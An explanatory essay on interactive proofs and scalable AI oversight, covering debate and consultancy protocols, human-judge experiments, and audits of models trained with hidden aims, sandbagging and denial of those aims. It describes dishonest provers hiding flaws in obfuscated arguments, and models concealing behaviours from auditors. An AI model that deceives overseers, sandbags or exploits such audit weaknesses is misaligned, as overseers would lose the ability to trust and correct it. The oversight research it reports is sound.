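The investigator catches a guilty Sam by making Sam answer before seeing the door log. Computer scientists have studied the same advantage since the 1980s, in a setting where they can calculate how often a liar goes undetected.

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover*, who may be lying, tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier sends challenges and judges the replies, whereas with a written proof, the prover finishes the text before the verifier starts checking it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the two properties that such a protocol needs. It must be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. Soundness covers every strategy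 a prover could use, so the verifier never has to assume that the prover is honest.

### Two graphs and a hidden coin

A graph here is a set of dots joined by lines. Two graphs are the same, or *isomorphic*, if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show in a report that two graphs are the same by writing down the relabelling for the verifier to check. Showing that two graphs are different is harder, because some pairs match on every simple measure, such as the number of lines, and still differ. Even for graphs with 20 dots, a report that ruled out every relabelling one by one would have to cover about 2.4 billion billion of them.

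The verifier can avoid all that work by asking a question:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier scrambles the labels on that graph and sends the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin.

If the graphs are different, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A lying prover therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024.

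None of the ten challenges depends on an earlier answer, so the verifier could send them all at once. The test therefore isn't live questioning in the strict sense. It works because the verifier keeps the coin tosses secret. A transcript is less convincing than taking part, because anyone who reads the ten correct answers later has to trust that the verifier did so.

### What IP = PSPACE adds

In other interactive proofs, the order of questions and answers is essential. The best-known result is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier with limited time can check by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. "Limited" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The two classes are the same, so a verifier can ask questions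 to check the result of a calculation that it could never carry out. Most complexity theorists believe that short written proofs cannot cover nearly as much.

The method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so if the verifier picks one of a million points at random, a false polynomial has a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 of passing. The prover has to state each polynomial before learning the point where it will be tested. A prover who knew all the points beforehand could choose false polynomials that match the true ones at those points.

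### What a chat usually lacks

These protocols work because the prover can't predict the challenges, the verifier can check the answers, and the claim determines the right answers. A conversation with an AI system often meets only the first condition.

If an overseer asks a model whether it would ever sabotage its developer's code, a safe model would say no, and so would a dangerous one trying to stay in use. The claim "this model is safe" doesn't imply any answer that a dangerous model couldn't also give, and the overseer has nothing to check the reply against. Asking twenty more questions of the same kind doesn't help. Unpredictable questions are easier to come up with than questions that would separate the two models, since the overseer can invent them on the spot, but an overseer who relies on published test questions loses even that advantage.

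A narrower claim can meet all the conditions. Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule has no double bookings. The records determine the right answer to any question about two sessions, and the overseer can look it up.

Many important claims fall in between, because people can judge them but not define them precisely. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a long legal contract drafted by a model. Whether a passage is acceptable depends on human judgement, which works as a black box that answers questions but does not come with a formula. The polynomial method needs a formula, and IP = PSPACE no longer holds once a calculation can consult an arbitrary black box.

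### When the person checking makes mistakes

The verifier in the classical theory is an algorithm that never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who does. The person reviews one fixed claim by asking a language model for details and checking them, and whoever designs the review has to supply two bounds for each round. One, *q*, is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, however the model answers. The other, written here as *e*, is the highest chance that the person carries it out wrongly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false claim then gets through a round with probability at most

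1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)

The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model multiplies two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and gives *C* as the result. To check *C*, the person picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*. If *C* is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so *q* is 1/2. Suppose the person makes a mistake in at most 1 per cent of checks, and an honest model gives a usable answer at least 99 per cent of the time. These values are close to those Zhang and colleagues assume. A wrong result then passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and a correct result passes with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98.

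| Checks that must all pass | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

An overseer who wants to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones needs exactly five checks. A sixth gives an honest model another chance to fail because of somebody's mistake. Redoing the whole multiplication would be an exact test, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the person gets it wrong about 6 per cent of the time, which is above the 5 per cent limit. This comparison depends on assumed error rates that nobody has measured in people. If the full multiplication were somewhat easier, it would meet both targets too.

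Random checks can be weak. If the conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the problem 1 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance of human error, the schedule would have to pass 332 random checks to reach the same 5 per cent limit. The organiser would do better to go through all 100 requirements once.

The mathematics supports random spot checks much better than it supports follow-up questions. The framework allows follow-ups on suspicious answers as long as the organiser keeps some checks random, but only the random checks count towards the guarantee. If each check has a one in five chance of being random, the required number of checks rises to 1,663. A good interviewer's hunches may catch far more than random checks do, but nobody can say in advance how often they will work against a model that adapts its answers.

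It doesn't show that dialogue is better than a document either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the multiplication check works just as well on a finished result, without any exchange. Their comparison favours small checks over one large one, but leaves open whether an overseer gains anything by asking for the evidence instead of reading it all in a document.

They also report simulations in which one model questions another without prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions and accepted 67 per cent of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged, compared with 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. Haiku may not have known enough to check the harder answers. A stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning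 GPT-5.5, did much better on the same test, accepting 73 per cent of the correct answers and 37 per cent of the wrong ones.

### Adding a rival, or doing without one

One way to deal with black-box human judgement is to add a second prover. In *debate*, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. In the simplest protocol in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one model writes out its whole argument in small steps, the other disputes one step, and the judge rules on that step alone. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

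*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), works out how little the judge has to read. For a calculation with about a million steps, 23 binary digits are enough. Twenty identify the disputed step, and the other three give its claimed result and its two inputs.

These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. One of the two models must argue for the truth and be able to spot the other's mistakes. In the 2023 protocols, the honest model must also be able to write out the full argument in steps that a person can judge, and those judgements define what is correct. The 2026 result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In experiments, judges have done better with two debaters than with a single adviser who is wrong half the time, but those experiments don't test whether the assumptions hold.

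Chen and colleagues find the assumption of a truthful debater especially worrying, so their protocols remove the rival and use a single prover that no one has to trust. In exchange, they assume either that the black box behaves like a simple polynomial or that the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because the verifier would have to check every answer if the conclusion depended on all of them.

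Suppose a prover can defend a false conclusion only by falsifying more than 5 per cent of the underlying answers. Then 40 random checks would find at least one false answer about 87 per cent of the time. But a single small error in a contract can be ruinous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. If one passage in 1,000 contains such an error, 40 random checks would find it only about 4 per cent of the time.

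Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could often make a task robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority view. This protects against careless judges but doesn't help much with the contract, because the prover would have to falsify only half of the answers about the one bad passage, which is about one in 2,000 of all the answers.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work of checking robust claims by returning the model to an earlier point in the exchange. The verifier saves the model's state once the model has worked out all its claimed answers, then asks for one of them. The verifier then restores the saved state and asks for another, so the model cannot adjust the second answer to fit the first.

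In one experiment, an image classifier stood in for the human judge. The verifier typically consulted it about 76 times, even for a calculation that would otherwise have needed 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't also reset.

### Flaws that nobody can point to

Barnes and Christiano encountered the main obstacle to debate in an experiment with human debaters and judges, which they reported in *Debate update* (2020). After fixing several other problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no solution to it.

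A later paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose two debaters are arguing about a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater says that it has none, splits the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of those claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, which could take longer than anyone can wait. If the opponent picks a range, the dishonest debater splits it into ten again, and this continues until a single number is left. Unless the opponent is extraordinarily lucky, that number isn't a factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

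When a questioner cannot name a specific wrong step in a flawed argument, the judge sees the same thing as in a debate over a sound one. Surviving hard questioning is therefore weak evidence for a claim that rests on many parts too difficult to settle. The 2023 protocols avoid this problem only by requiring the whole argument in steps that a person can judge, which may make it far too long to write.

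The best answer so far is *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits the claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten parts is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover splits that part in the same way, the next estimate will be off by about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gets almost no reward for hiding a flaw.

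Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover, using somewhat more computation than the prover does. How much more depends heavily on how many parts the prover splits a claim into at each stage. Each additional part multiplies the estimator's work by at least eight, so the prover can use only a few parts at a time.

Honest provers are also constrained, because their arguments have to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts make little difference to the conclusion. The claim that most studies of a drug found it effective is stable if two-thirds of them did, because it would still hold if a few of the studies were bad. A correct argument that depends on every one of many uncertain steps can lose. The protocol is therefore safer than it is useful, since it rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false.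 The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of the definition of stability, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects the error.

### Letting the speaker choose the check

An overseer who has time for only one check can still gain from asking a question first. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) gives the example of a worker who applies for a job and describes two earlier ones. The worker's performance in each was between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. The employer wants to hire the worker only if the two scores add up to at least 1, but the worker wants the job regardless. The employer has time to call only one previous employer, who will report the worker's performance truthfully.

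| What the employer does | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| Relies on the worker's word | 1/2 |
| Calls the first employer whatever the worker says, and hires at 1/2 or above | 1/4 |
| Asks about both jobs, then checks one answer at random | 1/4 |
| Asks the worker to name a job with a performance of at least 2/3, then checks it | 1/6 |

The worker's claim is useless on its own, since every applicant would claim to qualify. But using it to choose which employer to call cuts the error by a third, because a worker who did poorly in both jobs can't name an employer who would give a good report. The rule still wrongly hires someone who scored 0.7 and 0.1 and rejects someone who scored 0.6 in both jobs, but Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

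Checking at random does no better here than ignoring the worker, because a worker with one good job can tell the truth about that one, lie about the other and avoid being caught half the time. Random checking works better when a single fact is uninformative on its own. Suppose a suspect's lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. Learning one witness's true story doesn't show whether the other's differs. The judge's best approach is to make the lawyer say what both witnesses saw and then investigate one at random. If each witness could have told any of ten equally likely stories, this gives the wrong result 5 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the best rule without random checking.

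## Are people better judges of an AI's claims when they can question it?

The employer who asks a worker to name one good reference makes fewer mistakes, provided that both of them reason perfectly. Real overseers get tired, ask poor questions and believe the wrong people. Since 2023, researchers have measured how well people do in practice. They give a judge a question with two possible answers, without revealing which is correct, and let better-informed experts argue about it.

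In *consultancy*, one expert argues for an answer and the judge can question that expert. Debate adds an opponent. The judge may ask questions during the debate or only read the finished transcript, which then serves as a written report. Comparing debates with and without the judge's questions shows what live questioning adds.

### A story the judge can't read

Most of these experiments use the same task. The experts have a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words, and the judge sees only a question about it and two answers. In one case, the experts argued over how the narrator regards an Earthman who poses as an alien to get a job. The researchers choose questions that careful readers of the story always get right and that most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the text. They pair the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. The experts can quote from the story, and software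 marks every quotation that matches the text, so the judge can trust the quoted words but not the expert's interpretation of them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as stand-ins for future AI systems. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debating team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation, and a consultant working alone could write twice as much. The judge could ask questions in every round and decided when to stop. The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the expert for comparison.

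| Experts | Sessions | Judge correct | Information per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 0.09 bits |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 0.01 bits |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.00 bits |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 0.01 bits |

The judges could ask questions in all four conditions, so the table shows the effect of having an opponent but not the effect of questioning. With human experts, judges did ten points better when there was an opponent, which is only just significant. With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so a ten-point advantage is still possible.

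GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy and easy to catch. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60 per cent of the time.

The figures in the last column look surprisingly low for judges who were mostly right. Michael and colleagues measured information by how much the judge's stated probability for the correct answer rose, on a logarithmic scale. The judges started near 50 per cent, so becoming certain of the correct answer would gain them one bit. In human debates, they gained 0.09 bits a round over an average of 2.7 rounds, or about a quarter of a bit in total. A judge who was right 84 per cent of the time and always stated 84 per cent confidence would have gained 0.37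 bits on average. The actual judges were overconfident when nearly certain, which carries a heavy penalty on this scale. A judge who is 95 per cent sure gains 0.93 bits when right and loses 3.3 when wrong.

Michael and colleagues also deducted a small penalty from judges' scores for every extra round. With this penalty included, the average judge in the other three conditions would have scored higher by answering "50 per cent" at the start and stopping there.

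### What the judges had trouble asking for

In 52 per cent of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Asking for it directly didn't work well. If the judge asks "Is there any evidence for the other answer?", a dishonest consultant can say no, and an honest one might say the same.

In feedback sessions, the judges worked out better questions. They asked the consultant to extend a particular quotation, giving line numbers, or to quote from a part of the story that had not come up yet, sometimes picked at random. They also described the most plausible story they could think of for the other answer and asked the consultant to disprove it with quotations. These requests resemble the random checks in an interactive proof, since the consultant can't easily prepare for them and the software verifies the quotations.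 They depend on the quotation tool, because without it a consultant could answer every request by making something up.

Michael and colleagues had some reason to think that questions matter in debates too. In a pilot without questions, their impression was that judges were sometimes left with basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and that honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how clear their case was. The pilot produced no accuracy figures. Alicia Parrish and colleagues had earlier run short debates in which the judge asked nothing, and these had not made judges significantly more accurate. But those judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds, and the debates ended after one or two turns, so the lack of questions is only one possible reason the two studies' results differed.

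### The same debate with and without questions

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared static and interactive debates directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same kind of story, with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second copy picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one trained judges answered 47 questions each, giving 953 judgements across four conditions. In the *static* debate, the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds. In the *interactive* debate, the judge could send a message after each of the first two rounds to ask for clarification or challenge either side.

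In the static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and the human judge read the exchange, while in the interactive consultancy the judge asked the questions. No human judge read a single expert's argument without any questioning, so the trial can't show what questions add to a one-sided document.

| What the judge has | Who asks questions | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | Nobody | 60% |
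| One expert (both versions combined) | GPT-4-Turbo or the judge | 78% |
| Two experts, finished transcript | Nobody | 88% |
| Two experts, live | The judge | 88% |

Khan and colleagues describe accuracy as identical in debates with and without questions from the judge. This surprised them, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The comparison controls for length, since the experts had 900 words in total in every condition. Questions therefore changed what the experts wrote about without giving the judge more to read.

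Whether this shows that questions have no effect depends on how large an effect the trial could have detected. Each kind of debate received about 240 judgements. With accuracy near 88 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly six points in favour of questions to six points against. (This treats the judgements as independent. The same judges and questions appear in both conditions, so the true margin may be somewhat different.)

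Judges also had little room to improve. People who can read the whole story get at least 89 per cent of such questions right, and Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5 per cent for theirs. If questioning had lifted judges to that ceiling, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than half the time. A four in five chance of finding it would have required nearly 700 judgements in each condition. So the data rule out a large benefit, but they can't show whether questioning does nothing or removes a third of the judges' mistakes.

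Judges' mistakes suggest why their questions might do little once there is an opponent. In 67 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the matter. The judge couldn't ask for it without knowing that it existed. Only 5 per cent of those debates involved the honest debater failing to address something the judge had raised. In consultancy, where there is no opponent who has read the story and knows where the key evidence is, 74 per cent of mistakes involved the judge failing to extract that evidence from a dishonest expert.

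Questions may therefore help more when the judge faces a single expert. The significance tests offer a hint of this. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in both versions, but the evidence for this was much stronger in the static version (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Since judges scored the same in both debates, they probably scored a few points higher in the interactive consultancy than in the static one, which used GPT-4-Turbo's questions. But Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two consultancies, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

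When AI models judged instead of humans, on a larger set of 400 questions, every model was less accurate in interactive debate than in static debate. More rounds helped AI judges in consultancy but not in debate. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge who keeps asking questions becomes less inclined to agree with the consultant. However, extra rounds also give the judge more quotations, so the questions may not have caused the improvement.

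Pooling several people's judgements looks like a better use of an overseer's extra time. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent by combining up to six judgements on each question, weighted by confidence. Each judge had seen a freshly generated debate, so the variety of arguments may have contributed as much to the gain as the variety of judges.

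In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cited this comparison when they left interactive debate out of a much larger study. They used weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks of 128 questions each, covering reading, mathematics, code, logic and images. They read the earlier result as showing no improvement from letting judges ask questions. That describes the AI judges' results fairly but is a generous reading of the human judges' results.

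Their study includes a rough test of whether questions matter in consultancy. Cutting consultancy from three rounds to one, which leaves the consultant no chance to reply to the judge, did not significantly change accuracy. This conflicts with the improvement Khan and colleagues saw over more rounds. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and neither group varied the questions while holding the amount of text constant.

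### How much of the work do the quotations do?

Khan and colleagues also tested arguments and quotations separately, again with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. When the experts could only argue, the judge became less accurate, because the expert with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When the experts could only quote, the judge was much more accurate than with quotations and arguments together. The arguments therefore mainly helped the expert who was wrong, but the researchers kept them because people find bare quotations hard to follow. Nobody repeated this test with human judges, but 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

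Judges do better still when they can read the source. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5 per cent of questions correctly when given the whole story, compared with 75.6 per cent after a debate. Kenton and colleagues found the same in all three of their reading tasks, even for the weakest judge. An overseer who can get the underlying evidence and has time to read it should do so before arranging a debate.

Kenton and colleagues found that when judges could see everything the debaters could, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the question alone. The strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate on the text-only tasks. Much of the gain in the experiments with a hidden story therefore seems to come from giving the judge checkable facts that only the expert had, which a good written report also does.

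### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people on a subject they cared about. They asked 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, whether factual claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. The experts were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. The judges could question them in both debate and consultancy, and each arrangement had 448 sessions.

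Each judge answered once before the exchange and again after it, much as the appeals judges Bright and Arnold did with their cases. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

The average for consultancy hides two large changes in opposite directions. The table combines figures that Rahman and colleagues report separately for judges who initially agreed with the consultant and those who initially disagreed.

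| The consultant argues for | Sessions | Judge correct before | Judge correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

People who could question the AI tended to move toward whichever answer it argued for. Half of the judges who began with the right answer changed their minds when the AI consultant argued against it. Being able to ask questions evidently gave them little protection, though it may have given them some, since Rahman and colleagues had no condition in which judges read the consultant's case without asking questions.

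Debate helped mainstream judges most. Their accuracy rose by seven points with debate and fell by more than seven with consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both, and the difference between the two was not significant.

### What if the consultant may choose its answer?

In all these trials with human judges, the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer about half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this makes consultancy "a weak baseline to beat". An AI system that people use in practice is usually meant to give the right answer and often does, so a judge who listens to it will score much better than one who listens to a consultant in these trials.

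In the COVID-19 trial, judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If these rates stay the same however reliable the consultant is, judges' overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right.

| How often the consultant is right | Judge who questions it | Judge who always believes it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
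| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 88% | 78% | 88% |

A consultant that is right 88 per cent of the time would raise these judges' accuracy from about 61 per cent on their own to 78 per cent. Consultancy would look like a success by the usual measure, but the judges would have scored 88 per cent by believing everything the consultant told them. They do worse than that because they reject more of its right answers than its wrong ones. The overall score mostly reflects how good the AI is, just as a forecaster of Supreme Court decisions can look skilful by always picking the petitioner.

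Kenton and colleagues tested the objection by looking only at sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have picked itself. On the reading tasks, it picked the right answer to 88 per cent of questions. They compared this *open consultancy* with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it chose and the other has to oppose it. AI judges agreed with the chosen answer at least as often in consultancy as in debate, and on the reading tasks they were more accurate overall in consultancy. But when the chosen answer was wrong, judges noticed far more often in debate, though they also rejected a few more right answers.

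The objection is therefore correct about overall accuracy but less damaging for oversight. An overseer who trusts an AI to be right most of the time asks questions to find its errors. Making the consultant defend a wrong answer tests whether questioning exposes those errors, and Michael and colleagues intended it as a worst case. The half-and-half split is misleading only when someone quotes the average as if it described ordinary use.

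Judges may catch an assigned lie more easily than a sincere mistake. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when a consultant chose the wrong answer itself than when it was assigned one, probably because the questions that fool a strong model are harder. The 2025 study *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But in side-by-side comparisons, arguments against the models' beliefs were rated higher in quality, so judging by quality may not favor honest arguments.

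Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates and found that their judges became four points more accurate. Training consultants to convince the judge brought no such gain. Khan and colleagues had found something similar without training. When they selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The models in these early trials are several generations old, and if the pattern holds, a judge questioning a single current model would do worse than the averages from 2023 and 2024 suggest.

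### One critic, one reply

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is a more recent study in which no model was forced to lie. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. Software could check every solution, so the researchers knew which ones were correct.

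They measured the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each verdict, F1 combines precision *P*, the share of those verdicts that are right, with recall *R*, the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all catches no incorrect ones and so has a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent.

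Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In three of them, adding the critic raised macro-F1 by between 7 and 16 points over consultancy, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. On the programming problems, judges given a second consultant instead of a critic still scored lower than those given a critic.

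Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed few verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same conclusion 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The critic's first statement is in effect another written report, by an author with no stake in the solution, so the judge can get nearly all the benefit of an opponent without any exchange, at least on problems where the judge can inspect the solution.

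Elasky and colleagues also left out questions from the judge. In preliminary experiments with one model, Qwen3.5-122B, they had found that such questions had no significant effect on accuracy, which they considered consistent with Khan and colleagues' result. The human evidence behind that decision is still the comparison of about 480 debate judgements on 47 questions. It is weak evidence about a judge who can ask as many questions as necessary, or who has no opposing debater to rely on.

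How the judge used the critique mattered more than how long the argument lasted. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually worked through the problem to check what the critic had written. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed from consultancies. In debates, that fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had told it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were all machines, but a person with a confident critic could easily start checking less too.

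## Can questioning an AI system uncover what its documentation omits?

In the experiments with hidden stories and programming problems, researchers could check an AI's claims against the text or by running the code. An overseer who wants to know what a system card leaves out has to ask about the model itself, usually with nothing to check the answers against. To get around this, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim or habit and not to admit it, then ask auditors to identify the aim or habit.

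Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. Developers often train a model using a *reward model*, a separate model that scores its answers. The model in the game had learned to exploit a reward model's biases and to hide this aim. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The number of successful teams doesn't show how much they learned by talking to the model. General questions alone probably reveal little. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a replica of the model 100 such questions, and its answers disclosed only 2 of its 52 hidden behaviours. But nobody followed up on those answers, as a live questioner would have.

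*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors did much worse. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability by underperforming on tests. Two of the five models in the game did this, and the auditors had to work out which. When they could not train the models further, they caught one of the two and wrongly accused all three of the others. They were right about only one model, whereas calling every model honest would have been right about three. When they could train the models further, they were right about two. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the results suggest that a measure of auditors' success should count false accusations as well as the secrets they find.

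### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers used two ways of instilling it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

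The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could give the model instructions and exchange messages with it over many turns. After writing 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the investigator had | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
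| Chat, plus batches of answers whose opening words a helper had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus batches of messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Using chat alone, which is live questioning in the strict sense, the investigator found the behaviour about a third of the time. Chat worked best on habits that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery. In the other three rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once, ran them all and returned the results. When the investigator had to use the same techniques without the helper, it did no better than with chat. It often didn't try them, and it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

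An investigator using only chat could miss that the model favours Anthropic's staff. To notice the favouritism, the investigator would have to claim to work at Anthropic, and it had no particular reason to. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked there. These users reflected part of the training data, which the investigator never saw. The investigator now had a clue that conversation had not supplied, and it asked how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

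Tools that read or alter a model's internal calculations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confessing. Shenoy and colleagues reported a success rate of 44 per cent for the best of these tools across all 56 models.

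No method worked well on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows whether a hidden aim that arose by accident in a commercial model would be more like the easy cases or the hard ones.

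The scoring is also generous because the investigator gets ten guesses. Somebody who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without asking any questions and be right for about 71 per cent of the models. The investigator didn't have that list, but one of its guesses could still be right by luck. All 56 models have a secret, so the benchmark can't provide a false-alarm rate. An overseer wouldn't know whether a real model had anything to find, and would have to investigate all ten suspicions. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might get more out of the same conversations.

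### How an automated auditor works

Auditors already use AI to question models on a large scale. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steps below follow Petri's design and use an invented example.

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction* in ordinary language, such as "Find out whether the model hides its own mistakes when it keeps a company's accounts."
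2. An AI auditor makes a plan. It might invent a small company, a manager and a set of accounts containing an error that the model is likely to make worse.
3. The auditor plays the manager and also simulates the tools, so when the model opens a file, the auditor supplies its contents. It reads each reply before deciding what to do next.
4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different message.
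5. A judge model scores the finished transcript for deception and other problems, and people read the most worrying ones.

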